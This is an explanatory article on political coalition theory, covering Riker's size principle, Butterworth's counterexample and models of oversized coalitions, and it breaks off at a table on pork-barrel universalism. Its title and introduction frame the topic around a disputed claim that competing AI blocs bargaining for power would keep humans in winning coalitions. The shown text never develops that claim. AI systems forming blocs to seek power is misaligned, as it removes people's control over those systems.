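# Oversized coalitions: why actors take in partners they do not need, and whether AI blocs would take in humans

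## The size principle and what counts as an unneeded partner

A coalition is a group of actors who combine their votes, seats or armed force to get a result that none of them could get alone. The parties in a cabinet form one, and so do states that fight a war on the same side. Political scientists call a coalition oversized, or a surplus majority coalition, if at least one member could leave and the others would still win. Oversized coalitions are a puzzle because members want something for joining, usually ministries or a say over policy, and the others must give up whatever the unneeded member gets.

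The American political scientist William Riker put this question at the centre of coalition theory in 1962 with *The Theory of Political Coalitions*. He argued that rational actors build coalitions just large enough to win. This is the size principle, and many later researchers have tried to explain why real coalitions so often break it. Their answers also bear on a disputed claim that if several AI blocs of similar strength competed for power, they would keep humans in their winning coalitions. An AI bloc is a group of AI systems, with any institutions they run, that bargains as one party.

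### Five parties and 51 seats

In an example often used to explain Riker's book, five parties share the 100 seats of a parliament. Party A has 5 seats, B has 40, C has 26, D has 25 and E has 4. A party's weight is the number of seats it brings. The quota is the total weight a coalition needs to win, here 51.

Three pairs of parties reach the quota: B with C, B with D, and C with D. In each pair both parties are pivotal, meaning that the coalition would lose if either of them left. A winning coalition whose members are all pivotal is a minimal winning coalition. A and E belong to none of the three pairs. Malkevitch, in *Weighted Voting Games and Power Indices*, calls such a player a dummy: it has votes, but no minimal winning coalition includes it. (Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's index of voting power uses "pivot" in another sense. There, as *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* explains,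 the pivot is the voter who brings the total up to the quota when members vote in a given order.)

A surplus partner is a member whose departure alone would leave the coalition still winning. An oversized coalition is a winning coalition with at least one surplus partner. The table adds two oversized coalitions to the three minimal ones and shows each party's share of the ministries, assuming partners divide them in proportion to their seats.

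| Coalition | Seats | Shares of the ministries | Surplus partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 66 | B 61%, C 39% | none |
| B and D | 65 | B 62%, D 38% | none |
| C and D | 51 | C 51%, D 49% | none |
| C, D and E | 55 | C 47%, D 45%, E 7% | E |
| B, C and D | 91 | B 44%, C 29%, D 27% | B, C and D |

C and D each do better with the other than with B, so they should govern together and leave the largest party in opposition. They also have no reason to invite E, which would take 7 percent of the ministries and bring four seats they don't need.

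In the last row, any one of the three big parties could leave and the coalition would still win, so each of them is a surplus partner and none is pivotal. But if two left, the third would lose. Seat counts can therefore show that a coalition has a member to spare without showing which one.

### Riker's argument

Riker took his tools from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published a general theory of games with many players in 1944, and *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026) traces how Riker adapted it. He assumed that the game is zero-sum, meaning that the prize is fixed and the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Players may offer one another side payments for joining, which for Riker included promises about policy and even threats of reprisal.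 He also assumed that the players have perfect information and are rational, by which he meant that they want to win. Under those conditions, he wrote, "only minimum winning coalitions occur".

Because the prize is fixed, a coalition can win only what the players outside it lose, so a coalition of everyone wins nothing. Let n be the number of players, p the number in the coalition, and γ the amount a single player loses when it stands alone against all the rest. None of the n − p losers can lose more than γ, because each can always stand alone. The coalition can therefore win at most (n − p)γ, and each new recruit lowers that ceiling by γ. Until the coalition reaches the quota, a recruit is still worth adding, because the coalition cannot win without reaching it. After that, a recruit adds nothing to the chance of winning and leaves the members a smaller sum to split among more players.

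Expelling a surplus partner depends on the other assumptions. Members have to agree on who gets the savings, and side payments let them strike that bargain. They also have to know that the partner is surplus, which requires knowing everyone's weight and intentions.

Within that ceiling, the value of a winning coalition might fall steadily as it grows, rise before it falls, or stay flat. Riker claimed that only a coalition of minimum size can hold if the value falls steadily or stays flat. If the value peaks, he ruled out coalitions larger than the one at the peak. Damiani finds the argument largely verbal and short of a rigorous theorem, and some of its first readers had the same complaint. Morgenstern read the manuscript for Princeton University Press and advised against publishing it. Shubik refereed it for Yale and recommended it, though he thought that Riker relied too heavily on the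 zero-sum assumption and that much of the analysis would hold without it.

Riker qualified the principle for cases where information is poor. He imagined a game with 101 players, where 51 are enough to win. Two loyal blocs have 48 players each, so each needs three of the five uncommitted players. A bloc would make only three offers if it knew how the five were going to move. Without that knowledge, it risks getting only two acceptances, so Riker argued that the richer bloc should use its money to approach four or five players. It may then win with more than it needs. He hypothesized that the worse the information, the larger the coalitions leaders try to build, and the more often the winning coalition exceeds the minimum. Damiani objects that Riker never shows why the bloc should not just make better offers to three players. That is a fair criticism of the example, but the intuition behind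 the example is hard to dismiss.

Riker restated his principle for the real world as a claim that people create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". This qualification makes the principle harder to test, because anyone can explain away an oversized coalition by saying that its leaders were unsure of their numbers. Riker therefore looked at leaders who plainly knew they had too many supporters, and asked whether they tried to shed some. His main case was Andrew Jackson. By the 1820s the Federalist Party had collapsed and nearly every American politician claimed to belong to the same party. Riker argued that when Jackson took office in 1829, he drove people out of a coalition that was worthless because everyone was in it. Such cases can in theory test the principle, but Riker chose them himself, and a handful of chosen episodes cannot show how often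 leaders behave this way.

### Minimal or minimum

Riker wrote "minimum", but later writers often use "minimal", which means something different. A winning coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from winning. It is minimum if no other winning coalition has a smaller total weight. In the five-party parliament, three coalitions are minimal, but only the coalition of C and D is minimum.

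Brams and Fishburn (1995), in *When Is Size a Liability*, distinguish minimal winning coalitions, in which every member is critical (their word for pivotal), from those that also have the smallest weight. In a second article, *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games*, they report that players with less weight tend to have less bargaining power if any minimal winning coalition may form. If only the lightest coalitions form, players with less weight tend to have more bargaining power, so B's 40 seats are a handicap only in that case.

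The prediction that C and D will govern therefore depends heavily on the assumption that partners share ministries in proportion to seats. If they can divide ministries freely, B can offer C 60 percent and keep 40. C prefers this to the 51 percent it would get with D, and B prefers it to opposition, though D can make a counteroffer. Riker noted that in von Neumann and Morgenstern's three-person game, theory cannot predict which pair will win, and that in equilibrium the two partners split the gain equally. Any two of B, C and D can win, so despite their different seat counts they are in much the same position as those three players. Free side payments give C and D a reason to keep E out but give C no reason to prefer D to B.

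Some researchers count parties instead of seats. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, defines a minimal winning coalition as the smallest number of parties that can together secure a majority, and quotes Riker's principle with "minimal" where Riker wrote "minimum". The definitions often agree, but they can differ, as when four parties have 45, 20, 18 and 17 seats. The three smaller parties have 55 seats together and would lose their majority if any one of them left, so their coalition is minimal. It also has the fewest seats of any winning coalition. Taken literally, however, the party-count definition would make this three-party cabinet oversized, because two parties are enough for a majority if one of them is the largest.

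### Paying to stay in

In Riker's argument, the winners compare what they would have with and without the surplus partner. Robert Butterworth asked what the partner would give up to avoid expulsion. He published his counter-example in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1971), and Damiani works through the numbers in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*.

Five players have equal weight, and any three of them win. A coalition of three is worth 30, a coalition of four is worth 20, and a coalition of all five is worth nothing. Riker's reasoning implies that three members of a four-player coalition should expel the fourth and raise their payoffs from 5 to 10 each. The first three rows of the table follow Butterworth's case, and the last is one possible reply by player 5.

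| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 to 4 win and share equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| Players 1 to 3 expel player 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 |
| Player 4 pays the other three 6 each to stay | 11 | 11 | 11 | −13 | −20 |
| Player 5 wins over players 1 and 2 | 12 | 12 | −15 | −15 | 6 |

Player 4 ends up with −13, which is poor for a member of a winning coalition but better than the −15 it would get outside. The other three get 11 each instead of 10, so nobody in the coalition still wants to expel player 4, and the winning coalition has four members. Their gains come from player 5, which loses 20 as the only loser instead of the 15 it would lose if player 4 were also outside. The four members divide the extra 5 among themselves.

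Butterworth concluded that the size principle is "unsound in general" and proposed instead a limit on the number of players who can gain. In his example, only three players gain, and the fourth loses despite belonging to the coalition.

Riker replied in the same issue, in his *Comment on Butterworth* (1971). As Damiani reports the reply, Riker held that payoffs of 11, 11 and 11 amount to a three-player coalition worth 33, while the rules of the game make it worth 30. This answer looks weak because the coalition has four members, and 33 less player 4's loss of 13 is 20, exactly what the rules allow a four-player coalition. Player 5 loses an additional 5, of which 3 goes to the winners and 2 goes to player 4.

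Kenneth Shepsle gave Riker a better defence in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974). He agreed that Butterworth had found an important problem, but thought that both Butterworth and Riker had discussed equilibrium without saying which solution of the game they meant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution does not settle coalition size, because coalitions of three, four or five players can all support some of the outcomes it allows. Shepsle therefore added a test in which a player may object to an outcome by pointing to another coalition it could form, and the target of the objection may answer with a coalition of its own. He found that the outcomes which survive every objection are those in which three winners share the gains equally and two losers share the losses equally. In his abstract, he calls the result a "favorable appraisal" of the size principle.

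The last row of the table shows the kind of move that upsets Butterworth's arrangement. In a rejoinder to Butterworth, *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), Shepsle pointed out that the excluded player can try to draw two of the winners into a new coalition of three. It has 30 points to bargain with, the 20 it would otherwise lose and the 10 it would receive as a winner. If it offers players 1 and 2 a payoff of 12 each, all three are better off than before. Players 3 and 4 then have reason to start bidding too, and nothing in the rules ends the process. Shepsle accepted this and described minimum winning coalitions as unstable equilibrium points, meaning that forces push coalitions down to that size but fail to keep them there.

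Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith repaired Shepsle's argument in an unpublished 1975 paper. By Damiani's account, they required that every subgroup of a coalition receive at least what it could earn on its own. No four-player coalition in Butterworth's game can meet that requirement. Each member belongs to three of the four possible trios, so the trios' payoffs add up to three times the coalition's 20, or 60, and the average trio gets 15. A trio could get 30 on its own. The proof is clean, but it assumes that any subgroup that could do better alone will not accept the larger coalition, which is close to what the size principle was supposed to establish. Riker later turned to similar ideas in *The Minimum Winning Coalition* (1977) and credited Smith with pointing out their relevance.

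Other critics tried to identify the games in which Riker was right. Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, argued that only minimum coalitions form when the losers cannot gain by combining with one another, and that larger ones are possible in all other games. In Butterworth's game, two losers lose 30 between them if they combine and 40 if they do not. An expelled player can therefore reduce its loss by combining with the other loser, which leaves the winners with less. If a three-player coalition is worth 40 instead of 30, the losers gain nothing by combining, since each loses 20 either way. Player 4 can then offer the other three at most 40 in total payoffs, which they can already get by expelling it. Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, reached a similar conclusion and judged the principle valid only for a very restricted class of games. He also described a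 case in which the fourth member gives up so much to keep its place that the other three would be worse off expelling it.

The part of the theory that survives is narrower than Riker's original claim but still useful. In a contest over a fixed prize, winners have an ongoing reason to drop partners they do not need. A surplus partner can sometimes stay by making concessions to the other members, but it may then do nearly as badly as the losers.

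### Unneeded for what?

All of this takes the quota as given, but in politics the quota depends on what a coalition is trying to do. Suppose the government of the five-party parliament wants to amend the constitution and needs two-thirds of the seats, or 67. B and C have 66, so they now need a third party. Either A or E will do, although both were dummies when the quota was 51. C and D, who could govern alone at 51, cannot reach 67 even with A and E, so B has become indispensable.

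A second chamber can have the same effect. Suppose C and D hold 51 of the 100 seats in the lower house but only 48 of 100 in a senate that must also approve every law, and that E has 4 senators. E looks surplus if we count only lower-house seats, but the government cannot pass a law without it. Shepsle mentions a similar problem within a single legislature, where a majority on the floor is usually not a winning coalition if it lacks a majority on the relevant committee. A partner that is surplus under one quota may therefore be needed to meet the quota the government cares about.

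Of about 700 cabinets formed in 20 West European countries between 1945 and 2021, Improta classifies 31 percent as oversized coalitions and 28.5 percent as minimal winning ones. This is a poor result for Riker's size principle, which implies that oversized coalitions should hardly exist, although Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* describes research in which the principle does apply to military alliances. Improta suggests that Riker could attribute the failures to incomplete information, but a count of cabinets does not measure what party leaders knew, so this is the untestable excuse that Riker had tried to avoid. The quota is a more serious complication, because Improta uses lower-house seats, and some partners that look unneeded on that count may have supplied votes that their governments needed in an upper house or for a constitutional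 amendment.

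## Models in which extra partners make a coalition safer or cheaper

In Riker's model, a coalition expects to win with or without the surplus partner, so its members only compare the shares they would get. Later researchers allowed for members who break their promise to vote with the coalition, parties that leave a government mid-term, and rivals who try to buy votes away. An extra partner then affects the chance or the cost of winning, so even a leader who cares only about ministries may want more members than the quota requires.

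### Supporters who do not always deliver

Suppose a proposal needs 51 of 100 votes, and each coalition member votes loyally with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A coalition of exactly 51 wins only if nobody defects, which has a probability of 0.95^51, or about 7 percent. The last column of the table shows each member's expected share of a fixed prize that the members split equally whenever they win.

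| Members | Defections the coalition can survive | Chance of winning | Expected share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 7% | 0.14% |
| 53 | 2 | 50% | 0.95% |
| 55 | 4 | 86% | 1.56% |
| 57 | 6 | 98% | 1.71% |
| 60 | 9 | 99.9% | 1.67% |
| 65 | 14 | over 99.9% | 1.54% |

The expected share peaks at 57 members. Up to that size, each recruit's contribution to the chance of winning outweighs the reduction in each member's share, and beyond it the reverse is true. So members who care only about their own share, as Riker assumed, should want six more members than the quota. On average a coalition of 57 delivers 54 votes. The record will then show about three votes to spare, but the leader could not have known beforehand which ones they would be.

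Damiani's objection to Riker's 101-player example also applies here. A leader could instead spend the money on making 51 members more loyal, but each would have to be loyal with probability 0.9995 to match the 98 percent that a coalition of 57 achieves. Finding six more people who are loyal 95 percent of the time is usually easier. *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems* (Crombez 1994) lists low cohesion inside parties among the reasons researchers commonly give for surplus majorities.

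These figures depend heavily on members deserting independently. Suppose that a coalition of 60 consists of six factions of ten, and that each faction has a 0.05 probability of deserting together. Each individual is still loyal 95 percent of the time, and the average number of deserters is still three. But losing one faction leaves the coalition with 50 votes, so it wins only if all six stay, and its chance of winning falls from 99.9 percent to 74 percent. A coalition of 55, made up of five factions of eleven, does slightly better at 77 percent because there are fewer factions whose departure would defeat it. The coalition of 60 would need a seventh faction of ten to survive one desertion, which would raise its chance to 96 percent.

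In the extreme case, all members desert together or not at all, perhaps because a scandal has made the leader impossible to support. Every coalition of 51 or more then wins 95 percent of the time, so extra members from the same pool do not improve its chances.

An extra partner therefore helps against uncertainty if it is likely to vote with the coalition when other members don't. Even a recruit that is loyal only half the time, but independently of everyone else, raises a 55-member coalition's chance of winning from 86 to 90 percent. A recruit that shares the existing members' patrons, voters and grievances may add much less, even if it is usually loyal.

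### Insurance against a partner's exit

In parliamentary government, the danger is often that a whole party will leave the coalition. Suppose a party with 45 seats governs with a partner that has 10, and the quota is 51. The partner can bring down the government by leaving, so it can reopen the bargain whenever it is dissatisfied. The political scientist Gregory Luebbert, whom Crombez quotes, called this "a kind of blackmail". He argued that a leading party can avoid it by bringing in parties it does not need, which is the insurance motive for an oversized coalition.

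The newcomer has to be big enough to preserve the majority if the existing partner leaves. If the leading party adds a party with 8 seats, it can lose the partner with 10 and still have 53. If it adds a party with 5 seats instead, losing that partner would leave it with only 50, which is not a majority. The party with 5 seats is a surplus partner, because the other two have 55 seats without it, but adding it does not weaken the existing partner's threat to leave.

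The newcomer must have enough weight to keep the coalition at or above its quota if a member leaves. Let T be the coalition's weight before the newcomer joins, q the quota, w the weight of the member that might leave and n the weight of the newcomer. After the departure, the coalition's weight is T − w + n, which must be at least q. So n must be at least w − (T − q), the departing member's weight minus the coalition's existing margin over the quota. In the example, this is 10 − 4, or 6.

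The 45-seat party is still pivotal after it takes in the party of 8, because its two partners have only 18 seats between them. For the government to survive the leader's exit as well, the other members would need 51 seats without it. They could then govern without the leader, so a leader has good reason to take in enough partners that the government can survive losing any one of them, but not so many that they could form a majority on their own.

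#### Crombez's model

Crombez turned Luebbert's argument into a formal model with three parties. Each party's payoff is the value of the ministries it holds minus the squared distance between government policy and its own preferred policy. The leading party is the largest but has less than half the seats. The near party always has a third of the seats and stands at a distance of 1 from the leading party. The far party is the smallest and stands at a distance of 2 from the leading party. The parties know one another's preferences and vote as disciplined blocs, so the model leaves out the uncertainty of the previous example.

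The parties bargain in the following order:

1. The leading party proposes a government, including its members, its policy and the division of ministries.
2. The parties whose support it seeks accept or refuse. After a refusal, the leading party is likely to get another chance, but one of the others may get the chance to propose instead.
3. Once the government is in office, a partner can withdraw and call a vote of no confidence.
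4. If the leading party has another partner, it can reshuffle the ministries and adjust policy to keep that partner's support and survive the vote. If it has no other partner, the government falls.
5. After a fall, chance selects a party to make a final proposal, with probabilities equal to the parties' seat shares. If parliament rejects this too, a caretaker government takes over and every party gets a payoff of zero.

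The leading party always makes the first proposal. If another party refuses it, the leading party's chance of making the next proposal falls to halfway between certainty and its seat share. If a government forms and then falls, that chance is only its seat share. A sole partner therefore does better by joining the government and then bringing it down than by refusing at the start. To keep that partner, the leading party must give it as much as the partner could expect from a collapse.

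A partner in a three-party government cannot bring it down alone, because if it leaves, the leading party reshuffles and continues with the other partner. Each partner therefore accepts what it would have received from refusing at the start, which is less than it could demand if its exit would end the government.

The saving is easiest to see in the limiting case in which each party has a third of the seats and the leading, near and far parties stand at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Let the ministries be worth 15 in total, the value that Crombez uses in his own illustration. His formulas then give these results:

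| Government | Policy | Near party's ministries | Far party's ministries | Leading party's ministries | Leading party's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading and far | 1 | 0 | 4.33 | 10.67 | 9.67 |
| Leading and near | 0.5 | 5.08 | 0 | 9.92 | 9.67 |
| All three | 1 | 2.42 | 1.54 | 11.04 | 10.04 |

The leading party gives up less by taking two partners than by taking one. The two partners together receive ministries worth 3.96, while the far party alone would demand 4.33 for the same policy.

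The gain is small, however, even in this case, where a surplus majority has its largest advantage over a two-party government. The leading party gains 0.375 from the extra partner, and by Crombez's formulas that amount is the same whether the ministries are worth 15 or 150. The model leaves out the slower decisions and extra quarrels that a third party might bring, and even a modest loss from these would make the two-party government the better choice.

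Crombez describes the two partners as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party pursues its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The next table gives their payoffs in the same example, assuming a joint exit brings down the government.

| | Far party stays | Far party leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Near party stays | Near 2.4, far 0.5 | Near 4.8, far −2.3 |
| Near party leaves | Near 0, far 3.3 | Near 4.8, far 3.3 |

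Both partners would do better if both left, but each does worse by leaving alone. Unlike in a standard prisoner's dilemma, neither has a reason to betray an agreement to leave together. If the far party leaves, the near party gets 4.8 whether it stays or goes, and if the near party leaves, the far party gets 3.3 either way. Partners who can coordinate therefore have little to stop them from leaving together. Crombez acknowledges in a footnote that his results may change if both can withdraw at once. He also says that the leading party's threat might fail if the two smaller parties could form a government before it reshuffles.

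The extra partner must therefore be willing to stay when the other partner leaves. A close ally of the existing partner may have enough seats to replace it but still provide no insurance, because the two would leave together.

#### Weak leaders and strong leaders

Crombez's main prediction is that as the leading party becomes larger and more central, governments change from surplus majorities to minimal winning coalitions, and then to minority governments. In a minority government, the parties holding ministries have less than half the seats and rely on outside support.

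At the other limit of the model, the leading party has half the seats and a policy position between those of its rivals, and the far party has a sixth of the seats. With ministries again worth 15, the far party can expect a payoff of about −3 if the government falls. A policy halfway between its own position and the leader's would mean a loss of only 1. It will therefore support that policy without receiving any ministries, so the leading party can keep them all.

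Luebbert had started from the same worry about blackmail and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He expected surplus majorities where one dominant party, usually near the centre, wanted to avoid relying on a single partner. Crombez's answer is more convincing about bargaining power, because a leader has less to fear from a partner that would do badly if the government fell. But his model covers only three parties, and the leader of a real government might value a quiet term in office for reasons unrelated to ministries or policy. Crombez found support for his prediction in data on 184 governments, while Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, found mixed support for it in a larger set of countries.

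### Keeping a vote trade from unravelling

A coalition may also need extra members because its partners have to keep promises over a long series of votes. Legislators often trade votes, each supporting something the other wants. Americans call this logrolling, a word that Miller (1999), in *Logrolling*, traces to the early frontier.

Suppose five legislators each want a local project worth 6 to their own district. A project costs 5, and the five districts share the cost equally, so every project that passes costs each district 1. Three legislators agree to vote for one another's projects. If all three projects pass, each of the three gains 6 and pays 3, for a profit of 3. The two outsiders lose 3 each.

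The legislature votes on one project at a time. When the last one comes up, two members of the deal already have theirs. Each would save 1 by voting against the remaining project, and either of them can defeat it alone. The legislator whose project comes last can foresee this, so they have little reason to help the other two. The deal may then fail before the voting begins.

With a fourth member, every project has four promised votes and needs three, so one member who breaks a promise cannot stop a project and saves no money. Even a slight penalty for breaking promises then keeps each member loyal, provided that member expects the others to be loyal. But the members now pay for four projects, so each one's profit falls from 3 to 2. Two members could still defeat a project by breaking their promises together. Adding the fifth legislator protects against that as well, but cuts everyone's profit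 to 1.

The value of a fourth member depends on what else deters cheating. The three legislators don't need the fourth if they expect to trade again next year and a cheat would lose more than 1 by missing the next deal. If legislators don't trust one another at all, the coalition may need all five.

Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, built a more general model of this problem, in which a legislature chooses its voting rule and its members then trade votes. Before the trading starts, members have reason to want benefits for everyone, but once it has started, the winners have reason to shrink to a bare majority. They found that a legislature will almost never choose rules that guarantee either result. Coalitions are "minimally necessary", meaning just large enough to sustain cooperation, and this size can be anything from minimal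 winning to universal, depending on the conditions and the voting rule.

In the example, the fourth legislator is not needed to win any single vote, but the deal as a whole may depend on that legislator. A stricter voting rule does not solve the problem by itself. If the five legislators require four votes to approve a project, each member of a four-member deal can again block the others, and they need the fifth legislator to have a spare vote.

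The extra partner in a vote trade must have a vote on the later decisions, want something the others can supply, and be unlikely to break its promises at the same time as another member. When Volden and Carrubba compared five explanations of oversized cabinets, the evidence mostly favoured the vote-trading one, in that such cabinets formed where coalition bargains were harder to maintain.

### Making a coalition too expensive to attack

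In the models so far, members have chosen their own partners and given them part of their own shares. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, considered outsiders who buy votes and found that a larger majority can cost less in total than a bare one.

Five legislators are about to vote on a bill, and none of them cares whether it passes. A promoter who wants it to pass makes offers first. An opponent then sees those offers and can spend up to W to defeat the bill. Each legislator votes for whoever offers more, and there is no further bidding. The promoter wants the cheapest set of offers that leaves the opponent unable to win.

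Paying just three legislators, the obvious plan, is the most expensive one. The two unpaid legislators will vote with the opponent for next to nothing. The opponent then needs only one more vote and can spend all of W on whichever of the three is cheapest, so the promoter must pay each of them W.

If the promoter pays four legislators, the opponent gets the fifth vote almost free and has to buy two of those four. Any two must cost the opponent W in total, so paying each of the four W/2 is enough. If the promoter pays all five, the opponent has to buy three, so W/3 each is enough.

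| Legislators paid | Votes the opponent must buy back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | W | 3W |
| 4 | 2 | W/2 | 2W |
| 5 | 3 | W/3 | 5W/3 |

The savings are very large in a bigger legislature. With 101 indifferent legislators, a bare majority of 51 costs 51W. A majority of 60 costs 6W, because the opponent must buy back ten votes instead of one. Paying all 101 costs slightly less than 2W.

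The legislators have the opposite interest, because each member of a three-vote majority gets W and each member of a unanimous coalition gets only W/3. If the three could choose their partners, they would keep the others out, as Riker predicted. The larger coalition forms because the promoter decides whom to pay, and only if the promoter values the bill at 5W/3 or more. Below that value, the promoter does better to offer nothing, and the opponent wins cheaply.

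Paying everyone may not be cheapest if some legislators dislike the bill. Suppose three are indifferent, but the other two each need an extra payment of c to become indifferent. Three votes still cost 3W, four cost 2W + c, and five cost 5W/3 + 2c. Paying all five is cheapest if c is less than W/3, and paying four is cheapest if c is between W/3 and W. The minimal winning coalition is cheapest only if c is greater than W, which means that each of the two dislikes the bill by more than the opponent's entire budget. This fits Groseclose and Snyder's conclusion that minimal winning coalitions should be rare.

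*Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) works out when the winning buyer's best coalition is a bare majority and when it is the whole legislature. It also shows by counterexample that the necessary condition Groseclose and Snyder had given for bare majorities was wrong. Their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (Groseclose and Snyder 2000), accepts the counterexample and shows that their claim holds if the winner does not pay every member of its coalition. The correction does not affect the five-legislator calculation.

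A more serious limitation of Groseclose and Snyder's model is that the opponent attacks only once and the promoter cannot respond. Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky later studied vote buying in which the two sides can keep responding to each other's offers. The promoter then has much less reason to pay for a large majority in advance. It can buy three votes cheaply and wait. If the opponent buys one away, the promoter can raise its offer to that legislator or approach another. If both sides know that the promoter can outlast the opponent, the opponent may never bid, and the promoter wins with its original three votes. Groseclose and Snyder's result therefore suits contests with a deadline, in which one side has to reveal its offers before the other makes a final move.

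#### When one buyer faces a reluctant committee

Extra votes can also save money when there is no rival buyer. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes a single buyer who needs two votes from a committee of three, whose members may each lose as much as 1 if the proposal passes. If the buyer pays only two members, each knows that the proposal will fail without their vote, so the buyer has to offer each the full 1, for a total of 2. If the buyer makes offers to all three, no member can be sure that their vote decides the result. A member who expects the other two to accept gains by taking the money, because refusing would not stop the proposal. The buyer can then offer each member less, and paying all three costs less than paying two. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) also model a buyer facing a committee whose members would prefer the proposal to fail.

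This works only if the members act separately. If they could make a binding agreement to refuse, they would block the proposal and keep what they would otherwise lose. Crombez's leading party faces the same risk when its partners can leave together.

In all these versions, the extra partner must have a vote or some other weight that counts towards the result. The promoter pays the fourth and fifth legislators because the opponent could otherwise use their votes. The promoter would have no reason to pay a sixth person who sympathised with the bill but had no vote, since the opponent couldn't use that person either.

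#### Benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying

Riker assumed a fixed prize, but governments also provide some goods that benefit everyone at once. Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, modelled a legislature that divides a budget between a good all members enjoy and projects that each benefit a single district. A randomly selected member proposes a division. If a majority rejects it, the budget loses some of its value and the legislature tries again.

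In one example, five legislators divide a budget of one dollar, which shrinks to 80 percent of its previous value each time they reject a proposal. The result depends on how much each member values a dollar spent on its own project compared with a dollar spent on the common good. If members value the project dollar less, the proposer spends the whole budget on the common good and all five vote for it. If they value it one and a half times as much, the proposer spends about 45 cents on its own project and about 55 on the common good, and the vote is still unanimous.

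If the project dollar is worth three times as much, the proposer does better with a bare majority, giving two members 16 cents each and keeping 68. Under Volden and Wiseman's formula, the proposer switches to a minimal winning coalition at a ratio of about 2.06.

In the unanimous cases, the proposer spends nothing extra on the fourth and fifth supporters, because the common good that attracts the two votes it needs also attracts theirs. A large majority is therefore weak evidence that the proposer has shared generously. At a ratio of 1.5, the proposer keeps nearly half the budget and still gets every vote. The extra supporters don't need bargaining power for this to happen, but they must want the same common good as the members whose votes the proposer requires.

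### Partners who stand in between

Ideology can also make an extra partner attractive. In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that parties prefer to govern with their ideological neighbours, and he predicted what he called minimal connected winning coalitions. Crombez explains that the members of such a coalition are next to one another on a single policy scale, and that it includes no more parties than it needs to be both connected and winning.

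Suppose parties A, B, C and D, ordered from left to right, have 30, 8, 25 and 37 seats. A coalition needs 51 seats to win.

| Coalition | Seats | Minimal winning | Minimal connected winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 55 | Yes | No, because B lies between them |
| A, B and C | 63 | No, because B is surplus | Yes |
| C and D | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| A and D | 67 | Yes | No, because B and C lie between them |

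The size principle favours a coalition of A and C, which has the fewest seats of any winning coalition. Axelrod's theory rules it out unless A and C take in B. B is a dummy in terms of voting power, since every winning coalition in this parliament that includes B would still win without it. If B gets a ministry, it is only because its policy position lies between those of A and C.

Axelrod's theory allows two coalitions here. The Dutch political scientist Abram de Swaan proposed choosing the minimal connected winning coalition with the smallest ideological range. If A, B, C and D stand at 1, 2, 5 and 10 on a scale, the coalition of A, B and C spans 4 points and the coalition of C and D spans 5, so de Swaan's rule predicts the oversized coalition of A, B and C. If D moved to 8, C and D would span only 3 points, and the rule would predict their coalition instead.

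It is less clear what A and C gain from B. If partners share ministries in proportion to seats, B takes about 13 percent of them. In return, the average distance between pairs of members falls from 4 points to about 2.7, but A and C are still as far apart as before and have to settle their differences. B may help them find a compromise, but because it already prefers policies between theirs, it might vote for the compromise without getting a ministry. Crombez's minority governments rely on that kind of outside support.

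G. Bingham Powell offered a more specific reason, which Crombez summarises. A party that must govern with a distant partner brings in the parties between them to pull policy back towards itself. If government policy is the seat-weighted average of its members' positions, A and C produce a policy of 2.8. Adding B at position 2 moves it to 2.7, slightly closer to A. If B stood at 4 instead, adding it would move policy to about 3.0, away from A and towards C.

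Powell's argument therefore predicts which middle parties will be invited, while Axelrod's applies to any party in the gap. A small party can shift policy only slightly. Eight seats move it by about a tenth of a point, and A gives up 7 percent of the ministries to get that shift. Powell's motive is more plausible for a middle party that has more seats or stands very close to the party forming the government.

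Both arguments require parties to agree roughly on the main dimension of politics. If they divide over religion as well as economics, a party can lie between two others on taxes but far outside them on schools. Crombez describes Dutch politics before the 1970s in much this way, with the Catholic and Protestant parties near the centre on economic questions while each defended its own church's interests.

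David Baron and Daniel Diermeier offered another policy explanation for oversized governments, based on the status quo that remains in force if negotiations fail. An extreme status quo is bad for most parties, so they may accept less in return for joining a government that will change it. The government can then add extra partners while giving up little. Volden and Carrubba found no support for this prediction. They observed oversized coalitions of ideological neighbours, but concluded that such coalitions seem to form for reasons other than those Axelrod gave.

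## Models in which today's winners fear being left out next

In the models above, an extra partner helps a coalition win or hold together now. In other models, people will face one another again or must choose rules before they know who will win. They may share with members they don't need because they could soon be unneeded themselves.

### A project for every district

The standard example is pork-barrel spending in the US Congress. Evans (2011) defines pork-barrel projects as divisible benefits that go to specific groups, such as the residents of one congressional district, while taxpayers everywhere share the cost. A bare majority could keep every project for its own districts, but Congress has often given projects to nearly every district. The political scientist David Mayhew called this practice universalism in 1974 and suggested that it helped legislators win re-election.

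Barry Weingast argued in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (1979) that self-interested legislators would choose universalism if they did not know which majority would form. Suppose five districts each want a project that costs 6 and is worth 10 to that district alone. The five districts share the cost equally, so every project that passes costs each of them 1.2.

| Who gets projects | Tax on each district | Gain inside the coalition | Gain outside it | Average gain |
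|---|---|---|---|---|
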